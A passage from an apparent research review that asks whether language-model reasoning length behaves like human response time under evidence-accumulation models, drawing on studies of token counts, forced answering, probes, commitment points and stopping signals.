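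Some of the text a model produces may have little to do with reaching an answer. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, left out one comparison because a version of Grok without reasoning had produced 870,000 tokens on a benchmark where the reasoning version produced 48,000. They suspected that the version without reasoning had failed to stop or begun to repeat itself. A few such runs can dominate an average. Traces can also continue after the answer is settled, which forced answering can reveal.

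Users can limit the number of tokens, and when a trace reaches the limit, nobody knows how long it would have been. Statisticians call such data censored, because they show only that the true value is at least as large as the limit. Verma shows the effect of the limit with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. In the model's ordinary mode, with no separate reasoning trace, 59% of the outputs hit a limit of 256 tokens and 52% of the answers were correct. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.2% of the outputs hit it and 93% of the answers were correct. When Verma turned reasoning on and set the limit at 256, every run hit it, so the mean reasoning length was the limit itself, and we can learn almost nothing about the model from it.

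A higher token limit usually solves the problem, but not always. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent between 30,000 and 61,000 tokens of reasoning on a single request and used up its 64,000-token allowance before finishing the answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the model used the extra tokens for more reasoning.

### Hidden traces and reported counts

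Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS show the whole reasoning trace, so anyone who runs them can count its tokens. The leading commercial models hide the trace. In November 2026, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models stated that users could see a summary of the reasoning on request, along with the number of reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic never shows the raw trace either. It offers a summary written by a different model, and its newest models omit even this unless the user asks for it. The length of a summary is no substitute for the length of the trace, and Anthropic warns that the number of tokens billed will not match the number displayed. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a separate field gives the number of hidden tokens.

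Sometimes the reported number is not enough. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* compared OpenAI's o1-mini with open models and wanted to measure every trace with the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, but o1-mini's traces were hidden. The paper therefore estimated their length as

q · r / v

where r and v are the numbers of hidden and visible tokens that OpenAI reported, and q is the length of the visible text in Qwen2.5's tokens. This assumes that the two tokenizers differ by the same ratio on hidden and visible text, which no outsider can check.

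Reported counts of reasoning tokens may also be rounded. A user who posted *Am I begin overcharged for o1-mini?* on OpenAI's forum had received a count of 1,856, which is 29 times 64. OpenAI may have rounded the model's counts to multiples of 64, although a single number could be a coincidence. Such rounding would hardly matter for a trace of 10,000 tokens, but it would leave only a handful of possible values on easy questions. Newer models show no sign of it. *AI4Fire* (2026), a test of language models on wildfire tasks, reports median counts from 0 to 55 for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's guide now describes the reported number as exact.

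The Claude models in *AI4Fire* had a median of zero reasoning tokens, but the researchers warn that this does not prove that reasoning was off. The models may have answered directly, or the service may not have passed the count on. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may skip reasoning on a simple request, and that both the effort setting and the wording of the prompt affect how often this happens. A diffusion model has no counterpart to a response time of zero, so researchers would have to model separately whether any reasoning takes place.

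Even services from the same company can report reasoning tokens differently. In a post on Google's developer forum, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user shows one interface that listed 78 reasoning tokens for a response from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another interface listed only 15 tokens for the question, 18 for the answer and a total of 175, so the remaining 142 were presumably reasoning tokens.

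Even a correct total of a model's work may not measure how long it took to answer. OpenAI's pro mode adds up all the model's work on an answer and charges for the sum. If parts of that work ran in parallel, the sum would measure the cost of the answer but overstate how long it took.

### Depth within the network

Token counts treat all tokens alike. Chen and colleagues instead measured how many layers of the network it takes for the model's prediction of each token to settle. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, has 36 layers, which run one after another. A final step turns the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same step to an earlier layer's output gives a provisional prediction at that depth.

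For every token t and layer l, Chen and colleagues computed the distance D(t, l) between the provisional prediction and the final one. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and has a fixed maximum. The token settles at layer

c(t) = the smallest l for which D(t, l) ≤ 0.5

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in the last 15% of the network's layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer network. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of output tokens that meet this condition. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while the tokens after "=" and "+" and the tokens of the final answer settled late.

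This rule resembles a diffusion model because it records when a quantity first crosses a threshold. But the researchers chose the threshold, and the network runs through all 36 layers for every token, so a token that settles early takes as long to produce as one that settles late.

Chen and colleagues compared depth with length by testing eight versions of open models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, sampling 25 answers to each question. They sorted the answers into five groups, by deep-thinking ratio or by length, and correlated the ranking with each group's accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69 for the ratio and −0.59 for length. Length correlated negatively with accuracy in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

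The advantage of depth over length is smaller than it appears from the opposite signs of their correlations. Simply preferring short outputs would give a correlation of 0.59, and one measure of the model's confidence reached 0.61. Each correlation is also calculated from only five points. The correlation also depends on which distance is used. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on one mathematics competition, it was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.70 with the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence.

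The ratio has a more basic problem as a stand-in for response time, which is a duration rather than a proportion. In the geometry example, the wrong attempt had about 3,850 deep tokens (13.9% of its tokens) and the correct one had about 710 (19.0%), so a count of deep tokens would identify the same attempt as longer as total length does.

The ratio also fell when Chen and colleagues raised the effort setting, although accuracy improved. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each. In another test, the ratio over the first 50 tokens was about as useful for selecting good answers as the ratio over the whole output. Because the ratio is useful so early, it probably reflects the quality of an attempt more than the time spent on it. If it corresponds to anything in a sequential sampling model, it seems closer to the drift rate than to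 response time.

Depth resembles response time more closely in a looped model, which sends its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *SanSi* (2026) tested one on puzzles that need a known number of steps, each of which depends on the one before. On one kind of puzzle, the model was at least 75% accurate on puzzles of up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two loops and 11 after four. Extra loops therefore help the model solve longer puzzles, much as extra time helps a person. But the researchers read the answer after a fixed number of loops, so the test is closer to interrupting a participant than to waiting for a response.

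### Where a distribution of times comes from

Sequential sampling models predict a whole distribution of response times for each kind of problem. With greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, a model should write the same trace every time, so each question should give only one trace length. Small numerical differences can still change the text. Verma found that changing only the software that computes attention, one of the network's main operations, altered the output on 39% to 55% of prompts. But these differences come from the computing setup, and there is no reason to expect them to behave like noise in the evidence.

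To get a distribution, researchers have to let the software pick tokens at random and run each question many times. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token i a score of zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A token that is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1 is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and three times as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches one.

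*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* shows how this affects reasoning length. The study ran each of 160 commonsense questions 10 times on DeepSeek-R1 and 25 times on each of two other models. The spread in the table is the median, over questions, of the standard deviation of log reasoning length across runs of the same question.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Spread at that temperature | Spread at temperature 2 |
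|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 0.42 | 1.63 |

If these are natural logarithms, a spread of 0.42 means runs typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.5, and a spread of 1.63 by a factor of about 5. The same change of setting therefore made GPT-OSS-20B far more variable but barely changed R1.

Psychologists treat the spread of human response times as a fact about the decision that their models have to explain. In a language model, the experimenter partly sets the spread of reasoning lengths by choosing the sampling temperature, which also makes the noise in the process harder to estimate. No single temperature gives the correct spread, but the developers' recommended values, usually between 0.6 and 1, are a sensible convention because they are close to how people normally run the models.

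The study calculated that a stable average length required 5 runs per question for R1 at its recommended temperature and 18 for GPT-OSS-20B. At temperature 2, GPT-OSS-20B would have needed more than 268. Estimating the shape of the distribution, including its long tail, would take many more runs. A single greedy run is a poor substitute because greedy runs produced more extreme lengths, and some fell into long loops.

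Users often cannot change the temperature of commercial models. Anthropic's current models do not allow it, and the service that *AI4Fire* used fixed the temperature at 1 for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can still run these models repeatedly, but they cannot measure how much of the spread in the results depends on temperature.

### The clocks compared

The token count of complete reasoning traces from an open model is probably the best substitute for response time at present for testing an accumulation account. Researchers should run each question many times at the recommended temperature, with a token limit high enough that few traces reach it. Token counts from a commercial provider are a reasonable second choice when the traces are long enough that any rounding doesn't matter.

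| Clock | What it measures | What distorts it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The user's whole wait | Hardware, queues, other users' requests, speculative decoding, several questions in one request | Anyone, but only the operator of the server can control the conditions |
| Tokens in the full trace | The amount of reasoning text | Writing style, training, repetition, token limits; also the tokenizer when comparing models | Anyone who runs an open model |
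| Token count from the provider | The amount of hidden reasoning text | The same factors, plus possible rounding, missing counts and totals that combine several pieces of work | Customers of providers that report it |
| Deep-thinking ratio | The share of tokens that settle late in the network | The choice of distance and cutoffs, the effort setting | Researchers with access to a model's layers |
| Number of loops | Repeated passes through the same layers | The researcher may set the number in advance | Researchers who work with looped models |

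## Whether evidence builds up during a reasoning trace

Reasoning length can serve as a response time only if something like a running total of evidence builds up while a language model writes its reasoning trace. Researchers can look for this buildup by interrupting one trace after every sentence and asking for an answer each time, which is not possible with a single human decision.

### Measuring a model's leaning

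In forced answering, the researcher takes a finished trace, keeps the question and the first few sentences of reasoning, deletes the rest, and adds the end-of-thinking token and an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the sentence, and the probability it gives to its answer serves as a measure of confidence. If cutting a six-sentence trace after each sentence in turn produces the forced answers 36, 36, 40, 42, 42 and 42, the commitment point is the fourth sentence, because the forced answer stays the same from there on.

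The other method reads the model's internal state without interrupting it. At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that learns to predict something from these numbers, here the model's final answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes did little better than chance when they used the activations at a single token. Attention probes, which combine the activations of all the tokens so far and learn which ones to weight most heavily, succeeded.

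Forced answering makes the model answer when it might otherwise have kept comparing the options, and a probe may detect information that the model never uses. The two methods also give different results in some models. In small versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate during the trace, while the accuracy of forced answers stayed about the same.

### A sudden commitment

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B) to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The problems covered competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the most likely first token of the answer.

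On MATH-500, the confidence of GPT-OSS-20B was usually close to either its level before any reasoning or its level at the end of the trace. In the typical trace, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma, depending on the set of problems, and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and rechecking, but confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

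The jump also appears in the activations. A probe trained on some of GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces detected the boundary no more than two sentences late in 92% of the remaining MATH-500 traces and in 69–97% of traces from the other three sets.

These results cover only traces in which reasoning changed the outcome. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This selection is reasonable for locating the change, but the results don't show how often such a change occurs.

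Measuring confidence as a probability also makes gradual change look more sudden than it is. The total in a diffusion model is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 30, so that the total rises at a steady rate. The probability could then go from 0.6% to 15%, 85% and 99.4%, and the middle step would be 4.7 times as large as the steps on either side. A ratio of 4.6 is therefore compatible with steady accumulation over three or four sentences, but not over a whole trace of many sentences, because each sentence would then change the odds only slightly and no single step would stand out.

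To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces by 1 to 5. In one version they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it, and in the other they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after it.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
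|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When numbers are changed after the boundary, the model can still read the working that led to its answer, and perhaps the answer itself, whereas changes before the boundary may alter the answer. A stated answer can have a large effect. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), corrupting the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems cut a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with "The answer is" and a number, but by only 4 points when that sentence was removed. A fairer version of the number test would change only the working and leave every statement of the answer alone. The later text also has some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

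### Answers available before the reasoning

Boppana and colleagues compared two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. On MMLU, probes and forced answering predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually.

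Support for an answer did not build up in 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, where the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. In one of these traces, on a question about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

In other traces, the model's answer changed partway through. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, it at first leaned towards the answer correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

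Model size also matters. On MMLU, the probe could read the final answer early in the trace of the full DeepSeek-R1. In a much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that early commitment depends on how hard the question is for the model. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task, but they had already removed questions the models could answer without reasoning.

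*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used forced answering on four kinds of task. The forced answers often switched to another option for a sentence or two and then back, so the figures below include a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

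| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Traces in which the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 867 | 43% |
| Mathematics problems with numerical answers | 24% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 856 | 57% |

The paper's title fits tool choice well, but the answer changed in about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. The overall figure of 32% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

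Garcia's tests with school mathematics lie at the opposite extreme. Garcia stopped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after each step of its solutions to 200 problems and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% at the end. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer only about 4% after the first step. A 7-billion-parameter version gave similar results. The contrast with MMLU makes sense because a model can recall a historical term directly but has to work through the stages of a longer sum to get the answer. These were ordinary language models writing short solutions, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

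A model can even lean towards a decision before the first word of reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a function that changes the volume of a music player. They trained probes on activations from just before the trace began. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that did not, the probes identified which was which more than 90% of the time. Their accuracy dropped early in the trace but was nearly perfect by the end. Pushing the activations of Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool reversed up to 62% of its decisions not to call one, while pushing them in an unrelated direction reversed none.

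Such a leaning resembles a shifted starting point in a diffusion model. But the researchers intervened throughout the trace, which would also change the drift rate, so their results don't isolate the effect of the starting point.

### What a commitment point can establish

The text after the commitment point doesn't rule out evidence accumulation, because an ordinary accumulation process also has a commitment point well before it ends. In the random walk with thresholds at +3 and −3, an interrupted participant would name whichever direction was ahead. The last tie comes, on average, with 3.6 of the 8.1 glimpses still to go, so the forced answer would be fixed for at least the last 45% of the process. This is close to the shares that Datta and colleagues found.

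A higher threshold also increases the share of time after the last tie. With a drift rate of 0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 increases that share from 35% to 48%. When Datta and colleagues raised the effort setting of GPT-OSS-20B from medium to high on mathematics problems, the share of tokens after the last change rose from 28% to 52%. A threshold account would predict an increase, but extra checking would also produce one.

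Confidence after the commitment point is more informative. In the random walk, it climbs from 50% at the last tie to 77% at the threshold. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, it was already near its final level just after the commitment point. This counts against the accumulation account but doesn't rule it out, because probabilities near 100% can hide further growth in support. If the odds rise from 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, the probability rises by less than one percentage point. Plotting the logarithm of the odds for each trace would show whether support stops growing.

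### Ramps and steps

Performance on GPQA-Diamond improves gradually, as it would under accumulation, but the curve is an average over many questions, so it is open to the same doubt as the averaged recordings from monkeys. Suppose five traces each jump from 10% to 90% confidence in the final answer, all at different points. Their average confidence would rise in five steps of 16 percentage points, even though each trace changed only once.

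| Share of trace written | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Jump at 30% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Jump at 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Jump at 70% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Jump at 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Average | 10 | 26 | 42 | 58 | 74 | 90 |

The average rises in a straight line, although no single trace rises gradually. Garcia's accuracy figures have the same limitation, because a forced answer to a single problem is either right or wrong, and accuracy can rise gradually only when averaged across many problems.

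Neuroscientists have argued over this point. In 2015 Latimer and colleagues reported that a sudden step described the activity of single neurons in the monkey parietal cortex better than a ramp did. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that the activity of a population can still ramp when its individual neurons step. Others disputed the statistical comparison behind the 2015 claim, and such comparisons have proved difficult to make reliably. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* mentions a suggestion that different sampling distributions can lead to opposite conclusions, even in artificial data where the truth is known. In that study's own dopamine recordings, about half the trials looked like ramps and half like steps, and the researchers favoured ramps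 on other evidence.

Part of the difficulty was technical, because parietal neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are not grouped together, which made it hard to record enough of them during one decision (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*). Better electrodes made such recordings possible, and the single-trial data from Steinemann and colleagues support gradual accumulation in the population as a whole. But *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* found that two brain areas with similar average activity behaved differently on single trials, so similar averages are still poor evidence of a similar process.

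A forced-answering curve for a single trace avoids the averaging problem. On hard problems, the single traces that Scalena and colleagues examined look more like steps than ramps. But the measurement of 4.6 comes from one model on one set of problems, and splitting a trace into sentences hides any change within a sentence. For questions that the model can answer by recall, the curve is often flat because the answer is available from the start.

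The early parietal recordings also parallel that case, because the experimenters decided how long the dots stayed on the screen. According to *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, on most trials the monkeys had probably decided well before the dots disappeared. Later experiments let the animals answer when they were ready, so that the response time would be closer to the decision time. A reasoning model also chooses when to answer, but it often does so long after its commitment point.

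### Counting letters

The letter-counting task gives a clearer view of what a trace adds up, because the correct calculation is known exactly. Xue and colleagues presented each letter as a separate message and filled in the model's reply, "WAIT", until the last one. They then continued the same conversation in two ways, once with an immediate answer and once with a reasoning trace first. If xᵢ is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else, the correct calculation is a running total:

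zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ

The sign of the final total gives the answer. This total comes from a random walk without a threshold, and every letter should have the same influence on it wherever the letter appears.

To measure the influence of each position, Xue and colleagues estimated an integration kernel, a method that psychologists also use with people and animals. They took the model's final preference for one target over the other, y, and fitted

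y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T

across many trials. The weight wᵢ measures how far a target letter at position i moves the final preference. If the model counts correctly, all the weights are equal.

When the models answered immediately, the last few letters of the sequence had too much influence (a recency effect), with much higher weights than the rest. The weights were slightly raised at the beginning and low through the middle. The models gave less probability to the correct answer on longer sequences, even though the winning letter led by 6 in the sequences of 60 letters and by only 2 in those of 20. After a reasoning trace, the weights were nearly equal across the sequence.

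The even weighting seems to have come from the running counts in the traces that Xue and colleagues examined, rather than from the model looking back evenly over all the letters when it answered. The researchers recorded attention, the operation by which a language model draws information from earlier text, in four of the models. When these models answered, their attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones, with or without reasoning.

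The researchers conclude that the trace constructs a count the model did not have before. They acknowledge that the model may instead have formed a count while the letters arrived, with the trace only helping the model use it. They did not probe the activations for such a count. They also selected the traces for illustration and tested no model that uses more than 12 billion parameters per token.

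Practice with feedback did not make up for the lack of a reasoning trace. When the models played ten games in a row without reasoning and learned after each game whether they were right, they became more confident but less accurate, and relied even more on the latest letters.

The nearly equal weights are consistent with a full recount, which the trace lengths also suggested. Trace length depended much more on the number of letters than on how clearly one letter led, and irrelevant letters hardly changed it. These models seem to have accumulated evidence literally, by writing down a total, but they did not stop when the total was large enough.

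A second experiment also found that reasoning helps models give all the evidence its proper weight. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and language models looked for one special button among four. Pressing the special button produced red 90% of the time, and any other button produced red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the special button.

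The researchers fitted a model with a memory parameter, β. When β is positive, evidence from a round k rounds before the latest one has the weight

exp(−βk)

With β = 0.2, for example, evidence from ten rounds earlier keeps only 14% of its original weight. A negative β gives the earliest rounds too much weight, and β = 0 means perfect accumulation. Reasoning at high effort usually moved β towards 0, whether it started above or below 0. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. The activations of GPT-OSS-20B moved from a region associated with C to one associated with A at high effort, but stayed near C at low effort.

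Across eight models, high effort reduced the loss from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. At high effort, the models used the evidence better than people did but were worse at gathering it. This supports accumulation across rounds, where each press brings new evidence from outside the model. Because the game fixed the number of presses, it cannot test whether the models stop when the evidence reaches a threshold.

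### Evidence that the model writes itself

A model receives no new input during a single reasoning trace. The question already contains all the letters to be counted or numbers to be added, and the model can learn more only by working with them. In the dot-motion task, by contrast, a person who waits sees new dots, and accuracy improves because independent errors cancel out. Rereading a letter gives the model no new information about that letter, although it can reveal a counting mistake.

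This difference alone does not rule out a diffusion model. The participants in Beucler's base-rate experiment also had all the information in front of them, and a diffusion model still gave a useful account of their choices. The more serious problem is that each sentence in a trace depends on the sentences before it. A language model that has written a wrong intermediate result usually builds on it, so later sentences that agree with the result are not independent evidence for it.

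In the random walk, the certainty that a running total provides depends on whether the glimpses are independent. If three independent glimpses, each right 60% of the time, all point left, the total is +3 and "left" is right 77% of the time. If the second and third glimpses merely repeat the first, the total is still +3, but "left" is right only 60% of the time. A threshold at +3 would then no longer guarantee the level of certainty that made Wald's rule optimal.

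In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) observed something similar in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the probability of the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on 3. In several models, reasoning often improved accuracy but made the probability of an answer a worse guide to whether it was correct. The researchers attribute this to the trace, which has already implied the answer by the time the model gives it. Confidence was lower on average after longer traces, so length alone does not explain the effect. Agreement between separately sampled answers remained a reliable guide to correctness.

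Garcia tested an extreme case by giving models a correct worked solution that ended with a wrong answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong answer every time, while a 32-billion-parameter version almost never did. Earlier text therefore influences some models much more than others, and DeepSeek-R1's correction on the Python question shows that a model can also overcome this influence during a trace.

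A forced-answering curve measures the language model's estimate of how strongly the question and the text so far support an answer. In an ideal diffusion model, this estimate would equal the probability that the answer is correct. In a reasoning trace the two can differ, so a curve that climbs steadily towards a threshold might show only that the answer is consistent with the model's own earlier text.

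### One candidate at a time

In a race model, all the possible answers gather evidence at once, but the traces in the study by Scalena and colleagues often moved from one answer to another. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reached a temporary answer and then abandoned it before settling on its final one. These temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with at least one temporary answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. On three of the four sets of problems, the typical trace length increased with each additional temporary answer.

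Different traces for the same problem also tended to share their temporary answers. In MATH-500 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the typical overlap between two traces' sets of temporary answers was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. The temporary answers also came at similar points. This looks more like a set of stages, in which a particular problem leads the model to a particular intermediate result or tempting mistake, than like random fluctuation between competing answers.

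If so, a better comparison may be a search in which the model produces a candidate, tests it, and either keeps it or produces another. The length of the trace would then depend on how many candidates the model tried and how long each test took. Such a search can also produce a long right tail, since a few traces will go through many candidates. Finding that reasoning lengths are distributed like human response times would therefore not distinguish a search from a race.

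Forced answering may make the process look more serial than it is. Scalena and colleagues recorded only the most likely answer at each point, and they note that a sentence could shift probability between answers without changing which is most likely. A rival answer that slowly gained support would then seem to appear suddenly. Multiple-choice questions allow a better test, because all the options are present from the beginning and the probes of Boppana and colleagues give a probability for each. But in a race with independent accumulators, two options could gain evidence at the same time. Probabilities that must add up to 1 cannot show this, so the test would need a separate measure of support for each option.

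### Diffusion without thresholds

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* applies the mathematics of diffusion to reasoning traces in another way. It treats the model's internal state after each sentence as a point that moves through a space of many dimensions, with an average direction and random noise. Across eight open models and seven sets of reasoning problems, 40 dimensions accounted for about half of the variation in these paths. The paper's model of the paths switches between four regimes, each with its own pattern of movement.

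The paper uses the term "drift-diffusion", but its drift is how the internal state tends to change from one sentence to the next, whether or not the change favours an answer. The model also has no answer thresholds, so even an excellent fit would not explain when a trace stops or which answer it reaches. To turn it into a sequential sampling model, researchers would have to find a direction in the state space that corresponds to support for an answer, and show that traces end when the state has moved far enough along it.

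## What ends a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace ends when the language model generates the end-of-thinking token. Sequential sampling models, in which a decision ends when the evidence reaches a threshold, can also describe the trace, but only if the evidence determines when that token appears.

### The arrival of the end-of-thinking token

Let hₜ be the probability that the end-of-thinking token comes next at step t, given the question and the text so far. A trace ends at step n when the token fails to appear at the first n − 1 steps and then appears:

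P(length = n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ₋₁) · hₙ

*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning length this way, as the token's first arrival time. Response time in a diffusion model is also a first arrival time, the time at which the running total first reaches a threshold. But the formula holds for any reasoning model, so a theory of stopping has to explain what makes hₜ rise.

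The probability hₜ that a trace ends at a given token changes over the trace. If it were constant at 0.001, as in the simplest theory, traces would average 1,000 tokens, half would end within about 700, and 5% would run past 3,000. The natural logarithm of length would have a standard deviation of about 1.28, but when researchers ran the same commonsense questions many times at the recommended temperatures, the typical standard deviation was only 0.20 to 0.42. Yang and colleagues also found that the probability of the end-of-reasoning token is close to zero for most of a trace and rises only when the model is about to stop.

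Stopping would amount to a threshold on evidence if hₜ depended only on the model's confidence in its current answer. If the probability of the token that ends the trace jumped from 0 to 1 at 95% confidence, the trace would end as soon as confidence reached that level. If the probability rose gradually with confidence, the threshold would be noisy. In both cases, two traces with equal confidence would be equally likely to stop, regardless of their wording or length so far.

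Wording probably affects when a trace ends, because the end-of-thinking token competes with every other token. Liu and Wang (2025) observed in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* that this token often ranks among the ten most likely after a sentence, but below "wait", "or" or "but". Suppose a model has settled on an answer and the end token has a 5% chance after each sentence. The trace will continue for another 19 sentences on average. If the model were less likely to write "wait", and this raised the chance to 20%, the trace would continue for only four, with no change in the model's confidence.

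Training does little to discourage such habits. R1-Zero's rewards, for example, did not penalize checking an answer five times. Yang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning still discourages needless length, because it usually includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier model that wrote shorter responses. That penalty might keep traces from growing without limit, but it does not make a trace end at a particular level of confidence.

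### Confidence settles before the trace ends

*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) measured how long a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning about mathematics problems after its confidence levelled off. Confidence levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same traces ran to a median of about 3,700. These figures exclude the 13% of traces in which confidence never levelled off within the 16,000-token limit. The confidence measure can be high just because the model anticipates the format of the answer. But on one set of competition problems, the model was right 86% of the time when forced to answer at the levelling-off point, against 16% with no reasoning, so most of its confidence there came from the reasoning.

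*Concise-9B* (November 2026) describes a similar gap. The answer was fixed before the end in 88% of traces on one set of problems and 83% on another. The text after that point made up about two-thirds of the tokens in traces with a correct final answer and 59% in traces with a wrong one. The model therefore continued at length whether or not its answer needed more checking.

Jayabahu and Adeleke then looked for something inside the model that controls stopping. They averaged the model's activations at positions after its confidence had settled, and subtracted the average of its activations at earlier positions. They call the resulting direction in activation space the halt vector. Adding more of it at layer 18 during reasoning made traces shorter, with a correlation of −0.82 between strength and length. Adding a small amount shortened traces by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%.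 Other research had used a guessing game to build a direction that changed how confident a different model sounded. A version of that direction had almost no effect on trace length in this study.

A separate control for stopping is compatible with the accumulation account, since a threshold is one. But the halt vector need not represent a threshold on evidence. It separates late positions from early ones, and Jayabahu and Adeleke point out that pushing the model towards the late end should make it stop, because that is what it normally does there. The activations also keep moving in this direction well after the model can give the right answer. Growing support for the answer would explain that, but so would a signal that tracks how much of the trace has passed.

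Yang and colleagues found a signal of this second kind. They trained a small network on 200 traces to estimate, from eight successive internal states, what fraction of a trace remained. The network predicted trace lengths on GPQA-Diamond with a relative error of 0.27 for Qwen3-8B, against 0.50 for guessing the average length. Pushing the internal states towards "more remaining" lengthened the traces. The signal appears to track how much of the trace is left, but the network learned only from positions in the trace, so it may have picked up anything that changes steadily through the trace, including confidence.

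Penalizing length during training offers another test, because a lower threshold should shorten typical traces as well as long ones. Jayabahu and Adeleke found that a simple length penalty shortened long traces but not typical ones. The mean length on competition problems fell by 6%, from 6,280 to 5,911 tokens, but the median rose from about 4,100 to 4,414, and confidence still settled at about 1,650 tokens. Most of the saving came from the 6.6% of traces in which the model had reached high confidence and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

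The researchers moved the usual stopping point by training the model to reproduce the effect of the halt vector once it could answer correctly. After training on only 24 problems, the model used 20–24% fewer reasoning tokens on five other problem sets, with accuracy within 3 percentage points of the original. The cuts were larger on problems where more of the trace had been unnecessary. Training can therefore change when the model stops without much effect on when it can answer.

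### Software that stops the trace

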